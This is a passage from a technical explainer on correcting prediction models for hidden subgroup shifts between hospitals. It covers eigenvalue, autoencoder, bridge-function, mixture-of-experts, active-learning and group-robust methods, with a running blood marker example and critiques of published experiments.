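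Suppose next that the hospital has the district but no summaries, and applies the eigenvalue calculation to all its source patients together. Within each group the marker is now related to the disease, so a group's contribution to $B$ is no longer a multiple of its contribution to $A$. The equation becomes $\lambda^2 - 0.08\,\lambda - 0.086 = 0$, and its solutions are about 0.34 and −0.26. A risk can't be negative, so the hospital would notice that something was wrong. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ causes the same problem even if the hospital has summaries, because the arrow means that the summaries leave out something relevant in the record.

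Without the concept, other district shares fit the source data as well as 20 and 90 per cent do. For example, two groups with shares of 20 and 80 per cent reproduce every source proportion of marker, district and disease if group 0's risk with a raised marker is 0.85 instead of 0.8 and the group sizes change slightly. These wrong groups still give the same target prediction, 0.356. Recovering the subgroups is therefore not always necessary for prediction, and Tsai and colleagues use proxies to adapt a model without recovering them.

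Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that both the proxy and the concept are necessary. They compare their graph with results from causal inference, where removing either variable generally makes the effect of $X$ on $Y$ impossible to identify without further information about $U$. They also suspect that the proxy can't have arrows to or from the features, the concept or the label. Some related causal methods allow an arrow from the proxy to the label, but those methods don't recover $p(W \mid U)$.

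Region may well break this rule in practice. Pollution in a district can cause disease among rich and poor residents alike, and people who live far from a hospital may have thinner records regardless of income. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital usually can't test for such violations. They hope their result will encourage hospitals to collect suitable proxies and concepts deliberately.

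### Tests on simulated data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated datasets of 10,000 cases each. The figures below are for the shift described earlier, in which one of the two subgroups grew from 10 to 90 per cent of the cases.

The eigenvalue method works on counts, so the continuous features were first sorted into two clusters. The root-mean-square error in the estimated $q(Y \mid X)$ was 0.194 without correction and 0.056 with it. An estimate from labelled target data had an error of 0.004.

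Sorting an image or a long medical record into a few clusters would discard most of its content. A second theorem extends the method to continuous features and proxies, but the hospital then has to estimate probability densities instead of proportions, which becomes impractical with many features. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore also used an *autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks in which an *encoder* compresses each record, here into a guess at the subgroup, and a *decoder* reconstructs the record.

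In the structured version, the decoder follows the causal graph. It reconstructs $X$ and $W$ from the subgroup alone, $C$ from the subgroup and $X$, and $Y$ from the subgroup and $C$. After training, the encoder assigns a subgroup to every source record, and the developer can then proceed as if the hospital had recorded the subgroups.

| Method | AUROC in source | AUROC in target | Accuracy in target |
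|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 0.956 | 0.686 | 0.797 |
| Covariate-shift weighting | 0.911 | 0.327 | 0.920 |
| Label-shift weighting with the true label frequencies | 0.956 | 0.685 | 0.829 |
| Black box shift estimation for labels | 0.955 | 0.679 | 0.588 |
| Autoencoder without the graph | 0.955 | 0.673 | 0.794 |
| Structured autoencoder | 0.943 | 0.813 | 0.892 |
| Adjustment formula, subgroup known | 0.784 | 0.917 | 0.932 |
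| Model trained on target labels | 0.761 | 0.919 | 0.934 |

The structured autoencoder recovers a little over half of the AUROC that the uncorrected model loses in the target. An autoencoder that reconstructs all four variables directly from the subgroup recovers none of it, so the gain comes from building the causal graph into the decoder. The structured autoencoder does slightly worse in the source, where its AUROC is 0.943 instead of 0.956. This loss is far larger when the subgroup is known.

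Covariate-shift weighting ranks target cases worse than chance, with results that vary widely between training runs, yet its accuracy is second only to the two methods with extra information. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the simulation's formulas make roughly nine in ten target cases positive, so a model can have high accuracy by calling almost everything positive. The paper's main text rightly compares the methods by AUROC. Cross-entropy, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, supports the same conclusion as AUROC. The structured autoencoder scores 0.253, the uncorrected model 0.398 and covariate-shift weighting 0.421, where lower is better.

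The theory doesn't fully cover the autoencoder, which allows ten possible subgroups. The simulation has two subgroups and the proxy has only two values, so the fitted model breaks the theory's rule about the number of subgroups. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that more categories worked better, and describe such models as tricky to tune.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also varied the size of the shift and the quality of the proxy. The uncorrected model got steadily worse as the shift grew. With good proxies, both the autoencoder and the continuous version of the eigenvalue method recovered part of the lost performance. With the noisiest proxy (the one in the table), the continuous eigenvalue method did worse than the uncorrected model, even though its density estimates started from the true centres of the subgroups, which a real hospital would not know.

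Even the noisiest proxy in these tests was quite informative. The simulation's formulas imply that it indicates the right subgroup 84 per cent of the time, and the other two about 98 and 99.9 per cent. A patient's region is probably a much weaker guide to income. In the blood marker example, if the shares of the two groups living in the district were 50 and 60 per cent instead of 20 and 90, the determinant of $A$ would fall from 0.050 to 0.007, and the same sampling error would distort the estimates seven times as much.

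### Images as features and proxies

An autoencoder can miss the subgroups because it has to reconstruct the features in full, including the parts unrelated to the subgroup. In *Prediction under Latent Subgroup Shifts with High-Dimensional Observations*, Walker, Gretton and Sahani (2023) simulated cases with two informative features and up to 18 irrelevant ones, each randomly set to 10 or −10. Knowing the subgroup reduces the variance of an informative feature by only 0.09, whereas an irrelevant feature has a variance of 100. An autoencoder can therefore lower its reconstruction error much more by using its few categories to describe the noise than by using them to describe the subgroups.

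Their alternative never reconstructs the features. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of features within a subgroup can be written as

$$p(x \mid u) = \frac{p(x)\,f(u \mid x)}{F(u)},$$

where $f(u \mid x)$ is a neural network's estimate of the probability that a case with features $x$ belongs to subgroup $u$, and $F(u)$ is the average of that estimate over all cases. For $p(x)$, the method simply takes the training cases themselves. The network only has to judge which subgroup an image suggests, so it can ignore everything else in the image. Walker and colleagues treat the proxy in the same way but model the concept and label directly, and call the result a *partial recognition-parametrised model*.

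Expectation maximisation fits the model to the source, then runs again on the target features with everything fixed except the prevalences. The last step averages the predictions over subgroups as before. In the experiment, each population had 70,000 cases, and the prevalence of one subgroup fell from 90 per cent in the source to 10 per cent in the target. As the number of irrelevant features increased, this method's accuracy stayed high, while the structured autoencoder's fell to that of the uncorrected model. The formulas make the proxy right about 99.9 per cent of the time, so the experiment tests the method with irrelevant features but not with a weak proxy.

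Walker and colleagues then used CIFAR-10 photographs for both the features and the proxy. Each case had one photograph as its features and another as its proxy, and the subgroup influenced which class of object each photograph came from. With enough data, the method predicted labels in the target much better than the uncorrected model, which did poorly however much data it had. They varied the size of each dataset from 2,000 to a million cases. (CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 photographs, so the larger datasets must reuse them in new combinations.)

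This experiment shows that the method can find subgroups through images in the source, but not that it found the right mixture in the target. There were three subgroups, but the photographs used as features came from only two classes. The target photographs therefore determine only one proportion, the share from each class, while the mixture of three subgroups has two unknowns. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, the first subgroup could make up anything from none to about two thirds of the target without changing that proportion. Accuracy may be high even when the mixture is wrong, because it measures only whether the most probable label is correct.

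### One proxy and no concept

Many hospitals have no concept variable that sums up everything relevant in a patient's record. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) does not require one, and it allows the features to affect the label directly, or the label to affect the features. It still assumes that the proxy is independent of the features within each subgroup, and it requires at least as many proxy values as subgroups.

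Instead of using the concept, they assume that each subgroup has some typical cases, meaning features $x$ for which the probability of belonging to that subgroup, $p(u \mid x)$, is at least $\eta$, where $\eta$ is more than one half. Suppose that some X-rays come almost only from group 0 and others almost only from group 1. About 20 per cent of patients with the first kind of X-ray live in the district, compared with about 90 per cent of those with the second kind. All other X-rays give figures in between, so the two extremes reveal $p(w \mid u)$.

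If the typical cases are not completely pure, the recovered probabilities are only approximately right. Prashant and colleagues prove that the error in $p(u \mid x)$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1 - \eta}{2\eta - 1}.$$

This bound is about 0.06 when $\eta$ is 0.95 but 2 when $\eta$ is 0.6. Since an error in a probability can't exceed 1, the guarantee is useful only when $\eta$ is close to 1. The blood marker example doesn't meet the condition, because even among source patients with a raised marker, only a third belong to group 1.

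Prashant and colleagues argue that the condition is reasonable for rich data. They prove that $\eta$ approaches 1 as the number of features grows, provided each new feature adds enough information about the subgroup. But features that reveal the subgroup of nearly every patient also make the correction unnecessary, as with the X-ray that shows which scanner produced it. The method is most useful when the features clearly identify the subgroup of some patients but not of many others.

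Training has two stages. In the first, the developer trains an encoder, which estimates $p(u \mid x)$, and a decoder, which estimates $p(w \mid u)$, to jointly predict the proxy from the features. In the second, the developer trains a *mixture of experts*, with one prediction model, or "expert", per subgroup. The experts' predictions are averaged with weights $p(u \mid x)$. At deployment, the model estimates the new subgroup prevalences from the unlabelled target cases and updates the weights, while the experts stay the same. Prashant and colleagues report that this outperforms existing methods on synthetic and real data.

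Correct weights do not guarantee correct experts. For source patients with a raised marker, experts that predict 0.8 and 0.3 average to the observed risk of 0.633, but so do two experts that both predict 0.633, and the second pair's average would stay the same when the subgroup proportions change. Richer features can resolve this ambiguity, because each expert then learns mainly from patients who clearly belong to its subgroup. What it learns must also hold for the ambiguous patients, which is more plausible if the relation between features and label is fairly simple within each subgroup.

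The same theory applies when there is no proxy but there are several training populations. Prashant and colleagues give the example of health centres whose patients differ in socio-economic status, where only one centre has diagnoses. The centre then serves as the proxy, because the centre a patient attends gives some information about their status. The labelled centre must include every subgroup that occurs in the target.

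### Updating the mixture as answers arrive

Sales forecasters see actual sales within days of each forecast, and a method can use those figures instead of a proxy. Matsuno's method for source component shift works in two stages. The first uses expectation maximisation to divide past data into components, each with its own prediction model. The second keeps those models fixed and slightly adjusts their weights in the combined forecast each time a new sales figure arrives. If an earlier mix of customers returns, the forecaster can reuse the old models without relearning how the inputs relate to sales.

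The blood marker example shows how much it can help to know whether a patient has the disease. A raised marker is twice as likely in group 1 as in group 0 (60 against 30 per cent), so each patient with one is weak evidence that group 1 has become more common. The combination of a raised marker and no disease is seven times as likely in group 1 (42 against 6 per cent). In the variant where the marker is equally common in both groups, a raised marker alone gives no evidence about the mixture, but a raised marker without disease is still 3.5 times as likely in group 1.

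Without a proxy or a concept, the first stage can separate the components only by the form of the prediction models. If each component is a straight line, for instance, data from two components look like two crossing lines, and no single line fits them. With a yes-or-no marker and a yes-or-no diagnosis, a single table of risks fits the pooled data perfectly, so there is no such pattern. Hospitals may also wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis, and meanwhile the weights would still reflect the earlier mix of patients.

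## Predicting without recovering the subgroups

The target hospital can estimate a patient's risk of disease from their features without learning what the groups are or how common each is, as suggested by the earlier example in which the groups were wrong but the prediction was correct. Tsai and colleagues do this with a *bridge function*, which links the proxy directly to the label.

### A score with the right average

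In the blood marker example, 20 per cent of group 0 and 90 per cent of group 1 live in the district. With a raised marker, the risk of disease is 0.8 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. Give every patient with a raised marker a score, $h_1$ for those who live in the district and $h_0$ for the others, and choose the two scores so that the average in each group equals the group's risk:

$$0.8\,h_0 + 0.2\,h_1 = 0.8, \qquad 0.1\,h_0 + 0.9\,h_1 = 0.3.$$

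The solution is $h_0 = 0.943$ and $h_1 = 0.229$. Since the average score is right in each group, it is also right in any mixture of the two. In the target, 82.2 per cent of patients with a raised marker live in the district, so the average score over all patients with a raised marker is $0.178 \times 0.943 + 0.822 \times 0.229 = 0.356$, which is the correct risk.

In general, a bridge function $h(w, x)$ satisfies

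$$\sum_w h(w, x)\,p(w \mid u) = \mathrm{E}[Y \mid x, u]$$

for every subgroup $u$. Neither side depends on how common the subgroup is. Multiplying both sides by $q(u \mid x)$ and adding up over the subgroups gives

$$\sum_w h(w, x)\,q(w \mid x) = \mathrm{E}_q[Y \mid x].$$

This step assumes that, within each subgroup, the proxy has the same distribution in both populations and is unrelated to the features. The subgroups no longer appear in the result, which contains only the bridge and $q(w \mid x)$, the distribution of the proxy among target patients with features $x$. The target hospital can estimate this distribution from a sample of its patients and then make predictions for new patients whose district it doesn't know.

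The scores are not risks. In the target, patients with a raised marker have a risk of about 0.31 if they live in the district and 0.55 if they don't, compared with scores of 0.229 and 0.943. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. If the shares living in the district were 50 and 60 per cent instead of 20 and 90, the scores would be 3.3 and −1.7.

### The origin in causal inference

The idea comes from work on the effects of treatments. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, ask how a treatment $X$ affects an outcome $Y$ when an unrecorded variable $U$ influences both. Patients who received the treatment may differ from the rest, so their mix of subgroups is $p(u \mid x)$. The result of treating everyone depends on the mix in the whole population, $p(u)$:

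$$\mathrm{pr}\{y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)\} = \sum_u p(y \mid x, u)\,p(u).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(x)$ means that someone assigns the treatment instead of observing who gets it. Estimating the effect therefore requires learning a relation under one mixture and averaging it under another, as the target hospital has to do.

Kuroki and Pearl had solved this problem by first recovering $p(w \mid u)$. Miao and colleagues show that this isn't necessary if the data contain a second proxy $Z$. With the probabilities arranged in vectors and matrices, their formula is

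$$\mathrm{pr}\{y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)\} = P(y \mid Z, x)\,P(W \mid Z, x)^{-1}\,P(W),$$

and everything on the right side is observable. The first two factors together are the bridge function, and the third is the distribution of the proxy in the population of interest. For prediction, Tsai and colleagues in effect replace $P(W)$ with the target's $q(W \mid x)$. They offer two choices for $Z$: the hospital a patient attends, or the features themselves if the records also contain a concept.

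Unlike the eigenvalue method, this formula works even if the proxy influences the outcome directly, as pollution in the district might. It still requires that the proxy not influence the features within a subgroup.

### Finding the bridge with two source hospitals

The hospitals can't calculate the scores from the groups' risks, because they don't know those risks. They have only averages over the groups. From the original source, where 43.3 per cent of patients with a raised marker live in the district and 63.3 per cent have the disease, they get one equation:

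$$0.567\,h_0 + 0.433\,h_1 = 0.633.$$

Many pairs of scores satisfy it. One pair is the disease rates of the patients inside and outside the district, 0.454 and 0.771. Using those rates means treating the district as an extra feature and assuming covariate shift. The result for the target is 0.510, which is closer to the truth than 0.633 but still much too high, because the mix of groups has also changed among the district's patients. Tsai and colleagues use the same solution, $p(Y \mid W, x)$, to show in general that one source is not enough without a concept.

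Now add a second source hospital where group 1 makes up 50 per cent of patients. Among those with a raised marker, 66.7 per cent live in the district and 46.7 per cent have the disease, so

$$0.333\,h_0 + 0.667\,h_1 = 0.467.$$

The two equations have only one solution, scores of 0.943 and 0.229. Combining these with the target's district share of 0.822 gives a target risk of 0.356, with no need to estimate any group's size, risk or district share. For a normal marker, the same steps give scores of 0.014 and 0.443 and the correct target risk of 0.309.

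These calculations amount to drawing a straight line. If we plot each hospital's disease rate among patients with a raised marker against the share of those patients who live in the district, the target lies on the line through the two sources. A third labelled hospital would provide a check. If 55 per cent of its patients with a raised marker lived in the district, 55 per cent should have the disease. A very different rate would mean that there are more than two groups or that something has changed within a group.

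In this example the target lies beyond both sources, so the hospitals have to extrapolate. The prediction is 5/3 of the second source's disease rate minus 2/3 of the first's, which magnifies errors in both. With 1,000 patients from each of the three hospitals, the prediction has a standard error of about 0.045. If group 1 made up 25 per cent of the second source instead of 50, the two points would be so close together that the standard error would rise to roughly 0.3. A weak proxy would also increase the standard error, to about 0.24 with district shares of 50 and 60 per cent.

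### A concept instead of a second hospital

With a concept, one source can be enough. The bridge is a function $h(w, c)$ of the proxy and the concept, and the hospital compares patients who have the same concept but different features. Among source patients whose summary is "unclear", 60 per cent of those with a raised marker live in the district and 51.4 per cent have the disease. For those with a normal marker, the figures are 39.3 and 66.2 per cent. The line through these two points gives the same scores as before, 0.943 and 0.229, because within each group an "unclear" summary carries the same risk as a raised marker.

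To predict, the target hospital averages the scores over both variables:

$$\mathrm{E}_q[Y \mid x] = \sum_{w,c} h(w, c)\,q(w, c \mid x).$$

It therefore needs a sample of its own patients with features, proxies and concepts.

The bridge method also needs the features to vary for every value of the concept. In the example, every patient with the summary "raised" has a raised marker, which leaves one equation for two scores. The bridge method therefore could not complete the example without another source or richer features. The eigenvalue method needs this variation for only one value of the concept.

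### Completeness

A bridge that fits every source is useful only if it is also right within each subgroup. For patients with given features, let $D(u)$ be the expected label in subgroup $u$ minus the bridge's average there. If the bridge fits a source, $D$ averages to zero over that source's mix of subgroups. *Completeness* is the assumption that only the zero function of $U$ averages to zero in every source. Under this assumption, errors in different subgroups can't cancel in all the sources at once.

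Suppose instead that group 1 made up a third of the patients with a raised marker at both source hospitals. Risks of 0.9 and 0.1 would then fit just as well as the true 0.8 and 0.3, since both pairs give an average of 0.633. In the target, the wrong pair would give a risk of 0.189. Data from more patients at these two hospitals would not show which pair is right.

For a discrete $U$, Tsai and colleagues prove that the number of sources and the number of proxy values must each be at least the number of subgroups. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb for the number of proxy categories when estimating causal effects. Having as many sources as subgroups is not always enough, though. If there are three subgroups and the third hospital's mix is halfway between the other two, that hospital adds no new equation.

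The method still works when the proxy has more values than there are subgroups. If the hospitals recorded three districts instead of one, two sources would give two equations for three scores, so many bridges would fit. Miao and colleagues show that all of these bridges give the same answer when the sources distinguish the subgroups.

They also point out that hospitals can check whether $P(W \mid Z, x)$ has an inverse, because it contains only observed proportions. If a two-by-two matrix has an inverse, the proxy and the sources can distinguish two groups, but this doesn't rule out a third. Ghassami, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023), in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables*, describe completeness as untestable and derive bounds on causal effects that don't require it. The independence assumptions about the proxies are also untestable, according to *Efficient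 estimation of average treatment effects with unmeasured confounding and proxies* (2025), so researchers have to choose proxies using their knowledge of the subject.

### Continuous hidden variables

If $U$ is continuous, like income, no finite number of sources can guarantee the right bridge. The expected label is then a curve over the values of $U$. Each source gives one weighted average of that curve, and infinitely many curves fit any finite set of these averages.

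Tsai and colleagues construct an example in which $U$ is an angle between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Among cases with features $x$ in source $r$, its density is $(1 + \cos(ru))/2\pi$. Suppose a bridge has the error $D(u) = \cos((k+1)u)$ after fitting $k$ sources. The product of two cosines with different frequencies averages to zero over a full circle, so the average error is zero in sources 1 to $k$ and the developer would see a perfect fit in all of them. In the next population, source $k + 1$, the frequencies match and the average error is 1/2.

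An error like this oscillates faster as $k$ grows, so additional sources should reduce it if the expected label and the bridge's averages vary smoothly with $U$. Tsai and colleagues leave the rate for later work. The concept version avoids the limit on the number of sources because the features can take infinitely many values. It still assumes completeness, which fails if the features reflect only part of the variation in $U$. Miao and colleagues note that completeness holds in many common statistical models, including exponential families such as the normal distribution.

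### Estimating the bridge in two stages

Images and long records don't give a short list of equations to solve, so Tsai and colleagues use a two-stage regression. In the blood marker example, the first stage would replace each source patient's district with the share of patients who live there among those with the same marker result at the same hospital. For a raised marker, that share is 0.433 or 0.667. The second stage would fit a straight line that predicts the disease from this share, which gives the two scores. Regressing the disease on each patient's actual district would give 0.454 and 0.771 in the first source, the wrong pair from before.

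With richer variables, a single share isn't enough to describe the proxy's distribution. The first stage then estimates a *conditional mean embedding*, the average of many functions of $W$ for given values of the other variables. It does this by kernel ridge regression, which gives more weight to similar cases and penalises complicated solutions. In the concept version, the second stage uses a separate batch of $n$ source cases and chooses the bridge that minimises

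$$\frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - \hat{\mathrm{E}}[h(W, c_i) \mid c_i, x_i]\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises large or rapidly varying bridges, and Tsai and colleagues choose its strength $\lambda$ by cross-validation. The penalty matters because, with a continuous proxy, the equation for the bridge is *ill-posed*, as *Efficient estimation of average treatment effects with unmeasured confounding and proxies* notes. Very different bridges can have almost the same averages, so a small error in the data can greatly change the solution. The second stage has an exact solution, so it needs no iterative training. In the target, the developer estimates a new embedding of the proxy and the concept given the features, and combines it with the source bridge.

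### Experiments with one source and a concept

Tsai and colleagues first used the simulation by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, with 7,000 training cases. One subgroup made up 10 per cent of the source and between 10 and 90 per cent of the target. As the shift grew, the bridge method's AUROC stayed nearly constant and close to that of a model trained on target labels, while the uncorrected model, the standard corrections and both methods that recover the subgroup got worse. To test whether part of this advantage came from the extra target data, they also gave the continuous eigenvalue method the target's proxy values, but not its concepts. The method's performance did not improve.

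Another test used dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn shapes. The features were pictures of a heart, the hidden variable was its rotation, and the label was a number. The bridge method kept its error low as the target moved towards rotations that were rare in the source, and the other methods did not. But a picture of a heart shows its rotation almost exactly, so the relation between picture and label should hardly change. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method works on rare cases than that it corrects for a hidden variable.

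The only clinical data were chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public hospital dataset. The label was the absence of any finding, and Tsai and colleagues resampled the X-rays to change its association with the patient's sex. In the source, 10 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men had no finding. The proxy was age, and the concept was a numerical summary of the radiologist's report. With 1,000 training X-rays from each population, the method recovered much of the performance that the source models lost. However, the labels come from an automatic reading of those reports, so the target reports contained the answers in another form. Few hospitals without labels would have such reports.

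### Experiments with several sources

For the version with several sources, Tsai and colleagues reused the simulation but left out the concept. Each task had three sources of 3,200 cases each. The table shows the share of one of the two subgroups in each population and the AUROC in the target. The "best alternative" is the highest score among the other methods that don't use target labels, including those for combining sources and those for generalising to unseen populations.

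| Share in sources | Share in target | Pooled sources, uncorrected | Best alternative | Bridge method | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 and 30% | 90% | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 40, 50 and 60% | 90% | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 70, 80 and 90% | 40% | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

The bridge method closes about 59, 77 and 22 per cent of the gap between the pooled model and the model with target labels. In the last row, its lead over the best alternative is no larger than the variation between repetitions of the experiment.

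In a regression test, the method adapted well even though $U$ was continuous and there were only two sources, a case where the theory offers no guarantee. It worked because the label was $(2U - 1)X$ and the proxy's average was $2U - 1$, which makes the proxy times the feature a valid bridge for every value of $U$. A penalty on complicated bridges helps the method find one this simple. With a more complicated relation, two sources might not have been enough.

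The results on chest X-rays were worse. Without the reports, the version with two sources did only marginally better than a model trained on the pooled data, and no better than kernel methods that used the sources alone. Each source had 250 training X-rays, and the share of women with no finding was 10 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the sources may have been too few or too similar for samples this small. The blood marker example supports this explanation, since raising the share of patients in group 1 from 20 to 25 per cent in the second source makes the prediction almost useless, even with 1,000 patients.

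### Proxies that cannot tell some subgroups apart

A proxy may have the same distribution in several subgroups. In the drone example of Rahiminasab and colleagues, an inspector rates each manufacturer's quality but gives the same rating to manufacturers whose differences are too subtle to notice. Rahiminasab and colleagues put all values of $U$ with the same $p(W \mid U)$ into one *latent equivalence class*. The proxy's distribution in population $z$ is then a mixture over classes,

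$$p(w \mid x, z) = \sum_j \pi_j(x, z)\,p_j(w),$$

where $\pi_j(x, z)$ is the share of class $j$ among cases with features $x$, and $p_j(w)$ is the proxy's distribution in that class.

In place of completeness, they require that the table of class shares, with a row for each source and a column for each class, have full rank. So there must be at least as many sources as classes, and their mixes must differ enough. Two sources could then be enough for ten subgroups in two classes. They also assume *compatibility*, meaning that the same set of values, one per class, gives the expected label in every source when weighted by that source's class shares. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, they prove that all bridges that fit the sources give the same prediction in the target.

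That prediction can still be wrong. Suppose group 1 consists of two subgroups, 1a and 1b, which have the same marker rate and district share. With a raised marker, the risk is 0.1 in 1a and 0.5 in 1b. If the two are equally common at both source hospitals, group 1's average risk is 0.3 and every source figure in the example stays the same. If 1a instead makes up three quarters of group 1 in the target, the group's risk is 0.2 and the overall risk with a raised marker is 0.267. The bridge still gives 0.356, because 82.2 per cent of these patients still live in the district.

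This example satisfies the latent shift assumption, the rank condition and compatibility. With two sources and two classes, compatibility is automatic, since a line always fits two points. The proof has a gap because it assumes compatibility for the sources but not for the target. Closing it requires either that the expected label be the same throughout each class or that the subgroups within a class keep the same proportions in the target. Rahiminasab and colleagues list variation within a class as a failure case, but they describe it as one where no valid bridge exists, whereas here a bridge fits both sources perfectly. A third labelled source with a different balance of 1a and 1b would reveal the problem, because its point would lie off the line.

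### Choosing which cases to ask about

Proxy values can be expensive if an expert has to supply them. Rahiminasab and colleagues therefore propose PQAL (proximal quasi-Bayesian active learning), which starts with a bridge fitted to the sources, then repeatedly requests proxies for the cases where its estimate of the proxy's conditional distribution is most uncertain. Under an assumption about how closely this uncertainty tracks new information, they prove that the chosen cases cover every sufficiently distinct direction of variation among the available populations.

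PQAL also queries some target labels and uses them to adjust the bridge, with a penalty for moving it far from the original. In the experiments, it started with 35 cases per source and queried five more in each round, receiving the proxy for all five and the label for two of them.

The table shows the mean squared error for the largest shift in each dataset. "Few labels" is a neural network trained on the source cases and the few labelled target cases, without proxies. "Fixed bridge" is the method of Tsai and colleagues, which updates only the proxy's distribution in the target.

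| Data | Few labels | Fixed bridge | PQAL | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Simulated, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| dSprites | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Infant health programme | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| American census | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Excluding the model with all target labels, PQAL had the lowest error in 22 of 25 comparisons, which covered five sizes of shift in each of the five datasets. The three exceptions were at the smallest shift. Prashant and colleagues' mixture of experts, which requires a discrete proxy, had an error of 0.473 in the second row. On the two simulated datasets, choosing cases by uncertainty also gave lower errors than choosing them at random.

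These experiments support the algorithm more than the theorem. The discrete proxy creates four classes, but there were only two sources, so the rank condition fails. The other proxies vary continuously with $U$, so they create infinitely many classes. In the first three datasets, the two sources were also nearly identical, with average $U$ of about 0.33 and 0.35. The label also varied within each class, so a bridge fitted to the sources was not guaranteed to be right in the target. The target labels probably account for much of PQAL's advantage over the fixed bridge, but PQAL's lead over the network with few labels suggests that the proxies helped too. The features in the infant health and census data were real, but Rahiminasab and colleagues simulated the hidden variable, the proxy and the outcome.

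### What each method has to observe

The bridge methods don't require a developer to model the subgroups or know how many there are, but they do need the proxy in the target. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) draws the same comparison: the method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues needs only features from the target but relies on a concept in the source, while several diverse sources can replace the concept if the target also records the proxy. A hospital that can obtain only test results from the target would therefore have to recover the subgroups.

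| Method | Source data | Target data | Main requirement for the hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigendecomposition (Alabdulmohsin and colleagues) | Features, proxy, concept and labels from one source | Features | A known, limited number of subgroups with different risks for the same concept |
| Mixture of experts (Prashant and colleagues) | Features, proxy and labels; or features from several populations, with labels from one | Features | A limited number of subgroups, each with some typical cases |
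| Bridge with concepts (Tsai and colleagues) | Features, proxy, concept and labels from one source | Features, proxy and concept | Discrete or continuous; for each concept, the features must reflect all its variation |
| Bridge with several sources (Tsai and colleagues) | Features, proxy and labels from at least as many sources as subgroups | Features and proxy | Discrete, with sufficiently different mixes in the sources |
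| PQAL (Rahiminasab and colleagues) | Features, proxy and labels from at least as many sources as classes | Features, some proxies and a few labels | No change within a class that affects the label, unless the target labels can correct for it |

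## Training when the future mixture is unknown

All the corrections so far need some records from the target population. A company that builds a diagnostic model before it knows which hospitals will buy it has no such records, so it can't estimate the target prevalences $q(u)$. It can still look for a model whose error stays acceptable whatever those prevalences turn out to be.

### The worst mixture is a single subgroup

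A model's average error in the target, $\sum_u q(u) R_u$, is highest when every patient belongs to the subgroup with the largest error $R_u$. Over all possible mixtures, therefore,

$$\max_q \sum_u q(u)\,R_u = \max_u R_u.$$

The right side is the *worst-group risk*. If it is 0.2, the model's average error is at most 0.2 in any mixture of the same subgroups, including mixtures not yet observed at any hospital. As before, this bound assumes overlap and a stable distribution within each subgroup.

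In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues built a training method on this fact, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, give its objective as

$$\min_\theta \max_\beta \sum_g \beta_g\,R_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the group weights $\beta_g$ add up to one. Training adjusts both in turn. The algorithm draws a case from one group and raises that group's weight by a factor that grows with the model's loss on the case. It then rescales the weights and changes the parameters to reduce the weighted loss. Groups with high losses gain weight until the model improves on them. The method needs a group label for every training case, but not for new patients.

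Suppose the source hospital in the blood marker example had recorded each patient's group. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease.

| Model | Prediction, raised | Prediction, normal | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
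| Uncorrected | 0.633 | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.316 | 0.160 | 0.277 |
| Best for the target | 0.356 | 0.309 | 0.201 | 0.227 | 0.206 | 0.222 |
| Lowest worst-group risk | 0.325 | 0.353 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.217 | 0.222 |

The group-robust model in the third row has the same error in both groups, so its error is 0.223 in every mixture. That is within about 0.001 of the best possible model's error on the target population, even though the company has never seen that population. The uncorrected model's error could reach 0.316.

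### The price of one fixed model

No single model can be best for every mixture, because the right prediction for each marker result depends on the mixture. In the source, the group-robust model's error is 0.223 instead of 0.160. It also ranks source patients wrongly, with an AUROC of 0.236, because it gives a slightly higher risk to patients with a normal marker. That ranking is right in group 1 but wrong in group 0.

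The last row of the table shows that the robust model makes little use of the marker. Predicting a risk of 0.34 for everyone gives a worst-group risk of 0.224, almost as low as the robust model's. The marker has opposite associations with the outcome in the two groups, so a model that must work for both can hardly use it. A proxy that carries information about the group would help the model make better use of the marker.

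Group 1 also dominates the result because it is harder to predict. Even a model made only for group 1 would have an error of 0.222 on that group, compared with 0.111 for a model made only for group 0 on its group. The group-robust model gives up most of the error reduction the marker could provide for group 0 to bring group 1's error close to its minimum of 0.222.

A developer who can rule out some mixtures gives up less accuracy to guard against the rest. Jo and colleagues' general formulation lets the developer limit how far the proportions may move from those in training. If the company knew that group 1 would never make up more than half of a hospital's patients, it could predict 0.467 for a raised marker and 0.209 for a normal one. Its error would be at most 0.203 in any of the remaining mixtures, and 0.173 in the source.

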